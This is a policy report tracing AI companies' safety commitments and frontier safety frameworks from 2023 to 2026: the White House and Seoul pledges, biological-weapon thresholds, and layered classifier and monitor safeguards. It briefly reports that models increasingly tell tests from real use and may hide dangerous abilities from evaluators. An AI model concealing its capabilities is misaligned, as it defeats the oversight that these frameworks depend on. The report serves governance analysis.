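The companies agreed to test new models for bias and to discuss fairness in their public reports, but they set no limit on how unfair a model could be. For privacy, they set neither a procedure nor a limit. The White House had said in its introduction that earning people's trust meant "strengthening privacy protections" and ensuring that AI does not promote discrimination. In the seventh commitment, the companies promised only to prioritise research on these subjects and to work "generally" on "advancing privacy", alongside protecting children and empowering safety teams, without specifying what engineers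 should build.

The July text also covered very few models. Commitments that mentioned particular models applied only to those more powerful overall than anything already on the market, including GPT-4. A company that released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 did not have to test it or report on it under these terms. In September the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model, so the commitments covered each new flagship even if a rival had a better one.

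Some of the commitments called for outside oversight, but as Fortune noted the day they were announced, nobody said who would audit the companies or hold them to account. The text also set no penalty for breaking them. The FTC could have treated a broken promise as deception, as it did with Everalbum's promise to delete photos, but a commitment as vague as "advancing privacy" would have been hard to enforce.

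### A score for sixteen companies

In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues published *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the first comprehensive check on the White House pledges. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They then searched for evidence in what the sixteen companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, including blog posts, model cards, technical reports and policies, and ignored leaks and press reports. A company earned a point for each indicator that its documents showed it had met.

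Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, or 76%. The whole team then settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments was a main cause of the disagreements, so even people who had studied the text closely could not always tell whether a company had met a commitment.

The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%, and Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the separate commitments varied even more:

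| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Testing | 35% |
| Society's great challenges | 35% |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 17% |

The 92% figure overstates the companies' performance, because those with no audio or image models to watermark received full marks. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result in the table.

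Eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero on protecting model weights. (The 17% comes from the paper's summary. The body gives 23%, but that figure gives Palantir full marks, although the paper elsewhere lists it among the eleven.) Some signatories, such as Salesforce and Scale AI, develop few models of their own, so the commitment was a poor fit for them. But the six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, earned only 8 of their 18 possible points for protecting weights.

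Companies scored 20 percentage points higher on research into societal risks, the vaguest commitment with any content, than on testing. This does not mean that they took privacy and bias more seriously than weapons, because the societal-risk points were easier to earn. Wang and colleagues could not say what "protecting children" required, so they gave the point for any constructive step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta earned it for working with child-protection charities, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. On privacy, Apple earned the point and Anthropic did not. The demand to test for every danger on the White House's list was clearer, and only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had met it.

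The same effect appears within a single commitment, the one on information sharing. All sixteen companies had joined a forum, because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed evidence of sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute examine their models.

All these figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. The companies had promised to publish reports on new models, but no other evidence that they were keeping their commitments. OpenAI, for example, lost a point because it had published nothing about a programme for detecting insider threats. It may have had one, and companies have good reason not to disclose security details that could help thieves. The researchers accept this, but note that at least one company had disclosed something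 under each security indicator, so the others could probably say more without helping an attacker.

The scores also cannot show that the commitments changed anything. OpenAI had hired outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to do such testing. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing business fitted the commitments better. They recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did to keep it and what they would not otherwise have done.

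### From Bletchley to Seoul

Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where four major developers agreed to open their systems to government testing before release. Politico reported in late April 2024 that three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Outsiders learned of the delay only through the press.

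At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments asked companies to publish safety frameworks, meaning policies for finding and limiting severe risks from their frontier models. Sixteen companies promised to do so, and anyone could check whether they had. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, explains that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted.

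The signatories included companies from the United Arab Emirates, South Korea, France, Canada and China as well as the United States. China's government did not sign the declaration that other governments made in Seoul, but the Beijing company Zhipu signed the industry commitments. A group of Chinese companies later made similar pledges in China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that these used much of the same language as the Seoul commitments, including on testing for severe threats and on openness about what models can do.

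### The Seoul text, clause by clause

AGORA (2024), an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the full text of the Seoul commitments. In the opening paragraph, the signatories promise to publish a framework by the next summit, in France. This is the easiest promise to check in either set of pledges, because it commits each named company to one act by a deadline. The signatories said their approaches might change as the science developed, and promised to announce any changes and give their reasons.

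In the same opening, the signatories reaffirmed nearly everything on the White House list, from outside testing to bug bounties, but in shorter form. They still promised to report on their models' limits and research societal risks, but the Seoul text never mentions bias, fairness or privacy, all of which the White House list had included. The Seoul promises were more exact partly because the governments asked about fewer things.

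Eight numbered clauses follow, under three "outcomes". The first outcome, that companies manage risk effectively, takes up five of them.

Under clause I, companies assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it, how it might be misused, how well the safeguards work and, as appropriate, outside evaluations.

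Clause II requires a company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless adequately reduced. The company must check whether a model has crossed a threshold and monitor how close it is to doing so. It should also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A note at the end allows thresholds based on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting where people use the model, provided that it is possible to tell whether a model has crossed them.

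Clause III commits companies to explain how they will keep risk within the thresholds, for example by changing a model's behaviour or guarding its weights. Under Clause IV, they must have an explicit process for models that reach a threshold, and may continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold. Clause V commits them to keep investing in better ways to meet these commitments.

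Clause IV of the Seoul commitments goes well beyond the White House commitments, which never required a company to withhold a model because of a test result. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide an untrained person through making a known biological weapon. If tests show that a new model can do this, the company must add safeguards, such as blocking the relevant requests, and test those too. If people can still get the instructions out of the model, the company must withhold it. The promise not to develop such a model is harder to apply, because a company usually learns what a model can do by training it. By the time a test reveals the danger, the company can only stop developing the model further.

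The second outcome, accountability, has one clause, VI. Companies agree to follow the first five clauses and to assign the roles, responsibilities and resources for doing so, all internally.

The third outcome is transparency. Under clause VII, companies agree to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". They should share what they withhold with trusted parties such as their home governments, as appropriate. Under clause VIII, they agree to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess their risks and their adherence to the framework, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

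### What the companies had to define for themselves

| Words in the Seoul text | What each company had to decide |
|---|---|
| "severe risks" | Which harms to include |
| "deemed intolerable" | How much harm is too much, and who in the company says so |
| "adequately mitigated" | How well a safeguard must work |
| "trusted actors" | Whom to consult, and whether to follow their advice |
| "if they assess that residual risks would stay below" | Who makes the assessment, and on what evidence |

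These gaps matter most for clause IV. A company can promise to stop at a threshold without giving anything up if it sets that threshold at a level no model will reach for ten years. The governments had a reason not to set the level themselves, because developers had no accepted way to estimate such risks and were still inventing the tests. But the Seoul commitments left that decision to the companies, even though public bodies set the limits for aircraft and reactors.

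Companies used this freedom in different ways. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the twelve frameworks then in existence. Most companies concentrated on weapons, hacking and AI that speeds up AI research. Cohere and Nvidia also included unlawful discrimination in their definitions of "severe", which brought back a little of the fairness agenda.

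Nine of the twelve frameworks contained capability thresholds. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development, although clause IV of the Seoul commitments covers both. Cohere's framework set neither condition. A company could publish a framework on time and still omit the promise to halt, the strongest it had made in Seoul.

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, scored the same twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based partly on practice in aviation and nuclear power. The scores, reported in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, the central task of clause II. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps, including a pause in development.

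SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that their standard is severe for such a young field. They also calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would score 54%, so most companies could have done much better without inventing new practices. They found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without clear justification, despite the Seoul commitment to explain changes publicly.

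### Who published by the deadline

ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) treats the French summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, as the deadline. Three days earlier, the UK government had added four companies to its official list, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), bringing the total from 16 to 20. MLex (2025) reported that the newcomers were Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI.

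A month after the summit, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed the position of all twenty:

| Position in mid-March 2025 | Original signatories | Added in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Nothing published | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

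xAI's framework was a draft. IBM had summarised its existing procedures for governing AI, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published one for AI that runs on its devices.

Other counts differ because they treat partial efforts differently. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) says that eight of the twenty companies broke the promise to publish, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, looked at content as well as publication. It concluded that most of the original sixteen, including Meta and xAI, had fallen short of some part of their promise, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

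The companies' promise to publish a framework did not depend on having a frontier model, and a company that never expected to build one could have published a page saying so. Some of those that published no framework could still argue that they had no frontier models to write about, because the Seoul text applies only to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Inflection, for example, had lost two of its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed. The argument is weaker for Mistral and Zhipu, which kept releasing large general-purpose models.

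The deadline had some effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks in the days around the summit, having published nothing of the kind in the eight months since Seoul. The companies had no further deadline after the summit. In December 2025 METR listed the same twelve frameworks and the same six companies with none. Mistral and Zhipu, by then called Z.ai, still had not published by June 2026, when researchers finished collecting evidence for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The Seoul text sets no penalty for failing to publish, and the index lists both companies as signatories.

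## 2023 to 2026: how the companies' own safety frameworks work

Most of the companies that published a framework used a design that METR introduced in 2023, before the Seoul summit. Under this design, a developer states in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which protections it will have ready by the time a model gains them. Anthropic released the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the protections each level required, and Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put those protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, a few days before the summit.

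People who disagree about whether AI will ever help somebody make a weapon can still agree on what a company should do if it does. Sceptics can accept such a commitment because they expect it never to apply, while worried researchers get a plan in case it does. The AI principles of the 2010s won agreement by leaving the required action unspecified. A safety framework can specify the action because the people who need to agree on it differ mostly about what AI will be able to do.

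### The six steps

A framework of this kind works as follows:

1. The company names a harm grave enough to plan for, such as an epidemic that somebody starts with a biological weapon.
2. It sets a capability threshold, an ability that would make the harm more likely if a model had it.
3. It evaluates new models to find out whether they have the ability.
4. If a model has it, or if the tests cannot rule it out, the company applies safeguards matched to the threshold.
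5. Senior staff decide whether the safeguards are strong enough to release the model.
6. The company reports the results and the decision.

All twelve frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 cover safeguards for released models, accountability and future updates, and all but Naver's cover the protection of model weights. Fewer give details about testing. Nine companies state when or how often they will evaluate their models, and only seven say they intend to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing. A company that doesn't do this could wrongly conclude that a model is below the threshold for safeguards. Anthropic (2026) admits in its policy history that some of its tests before October 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

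Biological weapons are one of the harms that most companies plan for, and they are the best example of how the frameworks work because several companies have already had to act on their thresholds for this harm. In 2025, these companies released new models with extra safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*).

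### One threshold in three wordings

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines harm most clearly. "Severe harm" means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" more loosely for the worst potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates "severe" harm from "significant" harm, which has a lower threshold.

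OpenAI's text is the oldest of the three. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was replacing it. But OpenAI still used it the next month to classify a new model, Astra, according to the company's *Path to Astra*.

Each company has a threshold for helping people who are not experts:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("High") | Google DeepMind |
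|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novice" actors with a basic relevant technical background | "Low to medium resourced actors" |
| How much help | Enough to "significantly help" | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Help with what | Making or obtaining, and using, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats that add expected harm "at severe scale" |
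| Compared with what | Not stated | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | A world without generative AI |

"Counterfactual assistance" and "uplift" both mean help that people could not have got without the model, so the baseline in the last row matters. If a company compared each model with the one it released six months earlier, each might add too little to cross the threshold, even if ten such small steps had turned a useless assistant into a dangerous one. OpenAI and Google DeepMind avoid this by comparing new models with what was available at a fixed date in the past.

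The thresholds also differ in whom they cover. Anthropic and OpenAI describe people by what they know, while Google DeepMind describes them by how much money they have. A model that helped only trained virologists with little money could cross Google DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's, because those virologists are not novices by OpenAI's definition.

None of the three companies sets a numerical threshold for how much help a model can give. Suppose a trial showed that a model raised a novice's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure from 1% to 4%. That is quadruple the chance, but an increase of only three percentage points, and an evaluator couldn't tell from the words "significantly" or "meaningful" whether it crosses the threshold. The engineers who asked whether a fairness threshold was 80% or 85% would have the same question here.

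Anthropic and OpenAI add a higher threshold for new kinds of weapon. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without a human once somebody connects it to laboratory equipment. Anthropic's definition, the most exact of all these, involves a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. A model meets the threshold if it could replace the rare specialist the team would otherwise have to recruit, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, and the resulting weapon could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19.

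### Testing for the threshold

Companies cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so evaluators rely on substitutes. They ask a model questions about laboratory problems, have experts try to extract useful plans from it, and run uplift trials, which compare novices who have the model with novices who do not. OpenAI's tests cover five stages of making a biological weapon: forming the idea, acquiring materials, growing the agent, preparing it for use, and releasing it. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use relevant tools, for instance to order ingredients online.

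OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, to learn what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards. It runs automated tests first, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed the threshold. If the results leave doubt, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group can order a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment. OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to use it.

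Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its capability thresholds. These are meant to signal when a model might reach a capability threshold before the next full assessment. The company carries out a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model, and repeats it for later versions only if their capabilities have increased enough to undermine the earlier finding.

Anthropic has moved away from naming its tests in advance. Since October 2024 it has asked its staff for an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, and it concedes in its current policy that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" about the evaluations it will use to decide this. Fixed tests go out of date quickly in this field, but outsiders can check whether a model passed one, whereas they can only agree or disagree with an argument.

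Anthropic's assessments of its recent models relied heavily on judgement. It found that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the lower biological threshold but not the higher one, and called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same verdict on Claude Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. These findings are consistent with the current wording of the higher threshold, because a model can help a well-funded team a great deal without replacing the specialist. Under Anthropic's 2025 wording, which METR quotes, the higher threshold was the ability to "substantially uplift" the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Mythos 5 seems closer to that threshold than to the present one. Anthropic said it revised the threshold in May 2026 to match the danger better.

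The evidence behind the Mythos 5.1 verdict came mostly from people working with the model, according to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*. Experts and non-experts tried to get dangerous help from the model, which fell short on strategic judgement, original ideas and calibrated confidence in its advice. Such trials probably give better evidence than a multiple-choice test, but they are slow and almost impossible for anyone outside the company to repeat.

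Models also increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, which makes every kind of test less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release. OpenAI's framework partly addresses this. If a model might be hiding an ability, the company should either test in a way that overcomes this or assume a cautious upper estimate of the ability.

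### Safeguards and the decision to release

Once a model reaches the lower biological threshold, the company has to stop people from misusing it and thieves from copying it. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a package of protections called ASL-3. The main protection against misuse is a set of classifiers, separate programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic's 2024 plan for the package had four layers. Access controls limit who may use a less restricted model, classifiers act during the conversation, slower monitors check conversations afterwards, and staff respond to newly discovered ways around the other layers. The current policy adds payments to outsiders who find such workarounds.

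OpenAI has its staff choose safeguards instead of giving them a required list. They must work out each plausible route to the harm, choose safeguards against it, and set a measure of how well each one has to work. They can argue that users cannot get the dangerous answer, that monitors will catch anyone who does, or that only trustworthy people have access. This approach suits a company with many products, but OpenAI does not publish the level of success it will demand in advance. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

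Google DeepMind is more specific about theft than about misuse. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for protecting model weights. This takes the second level of a scale devised by RAND, an American research institute, and adds measures such as background checks and dedicated insider-threat teams. The company reasons that the people such a model would help most have few resources and so probably couldn't steal it. For misuse, its staff must write a "safety case", a structured, evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

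The companies differ more at the higher threshold. Under its framework, OpenAI would halt further development if a model reached the Critical level for biology, until the company had specified adequate safeguards. As of April 2025, it had not specified them. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to advise governments on detecting the threat. It recommends much more for the industry as a whole, including security at roughly RAND's fourth level, but says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

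At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. The company's leadership then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" but doesn't say which body that is.

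In the Mythos 5.1 case, Anthropic limited direct access to vetted people and organisations and released a related model, Claude Fable 5.1, with the biological safeguards it had used before. For the sixth step, Anthropic publishes test results with its models and, every three to six months, a broader Risk Report. It must explain in the Risk Report why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and must disclose if the report is redacted. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for major releases, though it may summarise or redact them. Google DeepMind "aims" to tell the appropriate government authorities if one of its models reaches a critical threshold and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

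### The six questions again

Applied to the lower biological threshold, the six questions get fuller answers than any of the AI principles gave:

| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | An unnamed "governance function" |
| What must they do? | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Apply safeguards and security of a "High" standard | Reduce the remaining risk and secure the weights |
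| When? | Continuously | Security during development; safeguards before outside release | Before outside release |
| By what measure? | Classifiers at least as robust as Anthropic's first ones | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | Risk "acceptable" |
| Who checks? | An outside reviewer, about once a year, on procedure only | A board committee; outsiders if OpenAI thinks it warranted | Internal legal, compliance and safety reviews |
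| What follows a failure? | Investigation and corrective action | Investigation and corrective action | An earlier review of the framework |

The fourth row is the weakest. Anthropic at least has a fixed point of comparison, which is whether a classifier blocks as many attacks as the first version did, but Anthropic would have to run that comparison itself. Somebody inside the company has to decide what "sufficiently" and "acceptable" mean.

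Outside checking is also limited. Anthropic's yearly review covers whether the company followed its procedures but not whether its decisions were right. Its policy requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only if the trust asks for one, or if the report both covers a model that could automate AI research and omits information a safety researcher would consider important. Those reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and may publish their criticisms.

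The three companies also set no penalties for themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI both say a proven breach will lead to "appropriate and proportional corrective action". Laws have begun to impose penalties, and companies address those laws partly in separate documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

All three frameworks let the companies consider what rivals do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, but only if OpenAI announces the change, judges that the overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind may accept the risk of its own model partly because other companies' models are weakly protected, since its release would then add less danger. Anthropic can use the same reasoning, but needs explicit approval from its board and the trust if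 the argument plays a major role in its decision.

This reasoning holds for a single decision, because restricting a second dangerous model protects few people if one is already freely available. If every company applies it, though, the most careless developer sets the standard for the rest. OpenAI's third condition limits the damage by requiring the company to stay safer than the worst developer, but it could still weaken its safeguards a great deal.

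### What OpenAI requires and what it permits

In 2025 Sam Coggins and colleagues sorted the provisions of OpenAI's framework by whether they demand, encourage, allow or forbid an action. They concluded that the framework does not guarantee any practice for reducing risk. It calls for evaluating only a small minority of the AI risks in a large catalogue compiled at MIT, and it allows the chief executive to deploy models with very dangerous capabilities.

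OpenAI's wording bears out much of this. The firmest duties concern internal paperwork:

| Required | Left to OpenAI's judgement |
|---|---|
| Run the automated tests on every covered model before release | Whether a doubtful case counts as a covered model |
| Send the results to the Safety Advisory Group | Whether to investigate further |
| Have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before releasing a High model | What is sufficient, and whether to accept the group's advice |
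| Publish results for major releases | What to redact or summarise |
| | Whether to bring in outside testers or experts |

"Does not guarantee any" is nevertheless severe. OpenAI does state that it will not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and an employee who saw one released with no safeguards at all could point to a plain breach. Most real decisions, however, will involve some safeguards, and the commitment offers no guarantee in those cases because the leadership, which also wants to sell the product, decides whether the safeguards are enough.

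### Meta, xAI and Naver

Other companies use the same mechanism in different ways, as the excerpts in METR's comparison show. Meta starts from outcomes, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with low or moderate skill, and describes scenarios that would lead to each. In one, small groups without expert training can consistently carry out complex laboratory work. Meta commits to stop development if a model reaches the critical risk level and the company cannot reduce the risk. But a model reaches that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, so Meta could argue that a model that only matches a rival's has not reached it.

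xAI relies more heavily on numbers. In the version of August 2025, it set a limit for releasing a model: it should answer fewer than one in 20 requests on a restricted list that includes questions about biological weapons. This is the sort of figure that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not give, and anyone with the list could check it. It is also a lenient one. If a model answered one dangerous request in 20 at random, somebody who rephrased a question 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95²⁰). A precise threshold makes that calculation possible, and so makes it possible to object.

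The South Korean company Naver has a safety framework that covers loss of control over AI and misuse such as making biochemical weapons. In it, Naver states when it will evaluate its models and under what conditions it would withhold one from release. METR found no capability thresholds in the framework, no conditions for halting development, and nothing on protecting model weights. Without thresholds, Naver can decide case by case what counts as too dangerous.

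### Why the thresholds describe abilities

AI companies set thresholds for what a model can do mainly because they can test that in-house before release. They have no way to test how many people want to carry out an attack, and there have been too few biological attacks to calculate a rate like the one used to set the aviation limit.

An invented example shows what a threshold based on ability leaves out. Two worlds have the same model, which can guide a novice through making a weapon, and the same safeguards:

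| | Few would-be attackers | Many would-be attackers |
|---|---|---|
| People a year who seek the model's help | 10 | 1,000 |
| Share who get past the safeguards | 1% | 1% |
| Share of those who carry out an attack | 1% | 1% |
| Deaths per attack | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths a year | 10 | 1,000 |

The model crosses the threshold in both worlds, but the second is a hundred times as dangerous. Whether safeguards that fail 1% of the time are good enough depends on the top row, which can't be inferred from the threshold. A company that declares such safeguards "sufficient" has either estimated that row or avoided estimating it.

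Stelling and colleagues, the SaferAI researchers who graded the twelve frameworks in 2025, want companies to make the estimate openly. In the method they draw on, a company first states the greatest risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then sets pairs of measurable thresholds. If a model's test score passes one threshold, its safeguards must pass the other, and the company must show by calculation why this keeps the risk below the limit. The calculation would rest on guesses, but critics could challenge each one, and a company that accepted more risk in a later version would have to publish the higher limit.

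However, a numerical estimate based on guesses can look more reliable than it is, and a company could adjust its assumptions until the product passed. Capability thresholds are at least tied to something evaluators observe. A company could use both approaches by keeping its capability threshold and publishing how often it expects its safeguards to fail.

### Are aircraft and reactors the right comparison?

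Stelling and colleagues borrowed many of their criteria from older high-risk industries and gave some criteria more weight than others. They made 780 judgements and published a reason and supporting quotations for each. The overall scores were low, and scores on the four dimensions were very uneven. The last column combines the highest score any company achieved on each criterion.

| Dimension | What it covers | Median company | Best practices combined |
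|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Finding known and unknown dangers, and how they could lead to harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Setting an acceptable risk and measurable thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, security and continued monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Who decides, who challenges them and who audits | 20% | 75% |

Most companies scored close to zero on looking for unknown dangers. On the danger of losing control of an AI system, they mostly described research they hoped to do, and few described safeguards. Only Anthropic documented in detail an executive responsible for risk, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

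Stelling and colleagues also found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to predict what a company would decide, judge whether its planned response was adequate, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. They suggest that the frameworks are more useful for a company's own planning than for helping outsiders hold it to account. This matches the weak entries in the fourth row of the comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

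The researchers graded documents, so a careless company with a thorough framework would score higher than a careful one with a brief framework. They also checked whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they did the scoring before Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026.

The standard is fairer on some dimensions than others. An AI company has no long accident record, no single-purpose product and no regulator to set its limit, so a poor mark for risk analysis partly reflects gaps that aren't the company's fault. Even combining every company's best ideas would earn only 39% for risk analysis, which supports this reading.

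Governance is different because a company needs no new science to appoint a risk officer, let internal auditors see the evidence or write down who can stop a release. Banks do all three. AI companies can do these things too, since every practice counted in the combined score of 75% was already in at least one company's framework. On governance, the comparison with older industries seems fair, and it is hard to excuse the median of 20% by pointing to the field's youth.

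One can also argue that AI should meet a higher standard than aviation did at the same age. Airlines learned from crashes, and each crash killed a limited number of people. Stelling and colleagues point out that some of the harms these frameworks address could be global or irreversible, which would leave no chance to try again.

### Where fairness and privacy went

The frameworks say very little about fairness or privacy, and OpenAI's shows why. OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the capability to cause harm, and a way to measure the capability. The harm must amount to at least thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

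The harm from a hiring model that rejects qualified women doesn't meet most of these tests, because employers discriminated long before 2021, the damage builds up over years, and courts can order compensation. OpenAI removed political persuasion from the framework in 2025 partly on these grounds, and said in the same passage that it studies bias in its products outside the framework. Anthropic leaves dangers short of catastrophe to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and Google DeepMind leaves them to Google's AI Principles and related practices. Fairness is therefore again left to the kind of document that never specified how to achieve it.

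Governments have similarly narrowed their focus. Bengio and colleagues covered bias and privacy in the first *International AI Safety Report*, in 2025, but dropped both from the 2026 edition to concentrate on dangers from AI's most advanced abilities.

One argument for the division is that a framework covering every harm would be long, and staff might use the same checklist for a biased answer and a biological weapon. Another is that capability thresholds would not transfer easily to other harms. They suit dangers that appear when a model becomes able to do something new, but a weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one.

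Privacy is harder to separate from safety, because the safeguards depend on monitoring users. Classifiers scan conversations as they happen, monitors search them afterwards, and companies may check the identity of people who want fuller access. Keeping records for longer makes misuse easier to detect. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had finished an internal study of how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Anthropic's safety policy mentions privacy only as a reason for redacting a Risk Report, and it sets no limit on how much of users' conversations the company may keep, or for how long, to protect other people.

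## 2024 to 2026: what companies did when the commitments became costly

A company can follow its safety framework easily until one of its models approaches a threshold. It may then have to delay a launch or add safeguards that make its product slower and more annoying to use. Several companies have faced this choice since 2024, and some accepted the delays or safeguards while others rewrote their commitments.

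### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's 2025 policy required the company to apply stronger protections if it had "not yet determined" that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, even if it had not confirmed that the model had reached the threshold.

Anthropic's staff had ruled out that any earlier model could significantly help somebody make a biological weapon. They could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, although they had not shown that the model could give such help. Anthropic therefore released it on 22 May 2025 with the ASL-3 package of classifiers and security measures. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started building the package before any model needed it. The safeguards had a commercial cost, because classifiers use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, such as a biology student's.

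Eight days before the launch, however, Anthropic had put into effect a new version of its policy that narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The old standard covered theft by employees with some access to the systems that process model weights, whom the new version excluded as "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic treated the change as minor, but Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thought it could exempt many staff. He objected that a company should not weaken a standard just before it has to meet it. Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic would have met the older standard.

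Critics also pointed to Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the next level, ASL-4, before training a model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic later dropped the promise. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treated the launch as evidence of retreat. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had technically broken the promise, since it had adopted ASL-3 only as a precaution.

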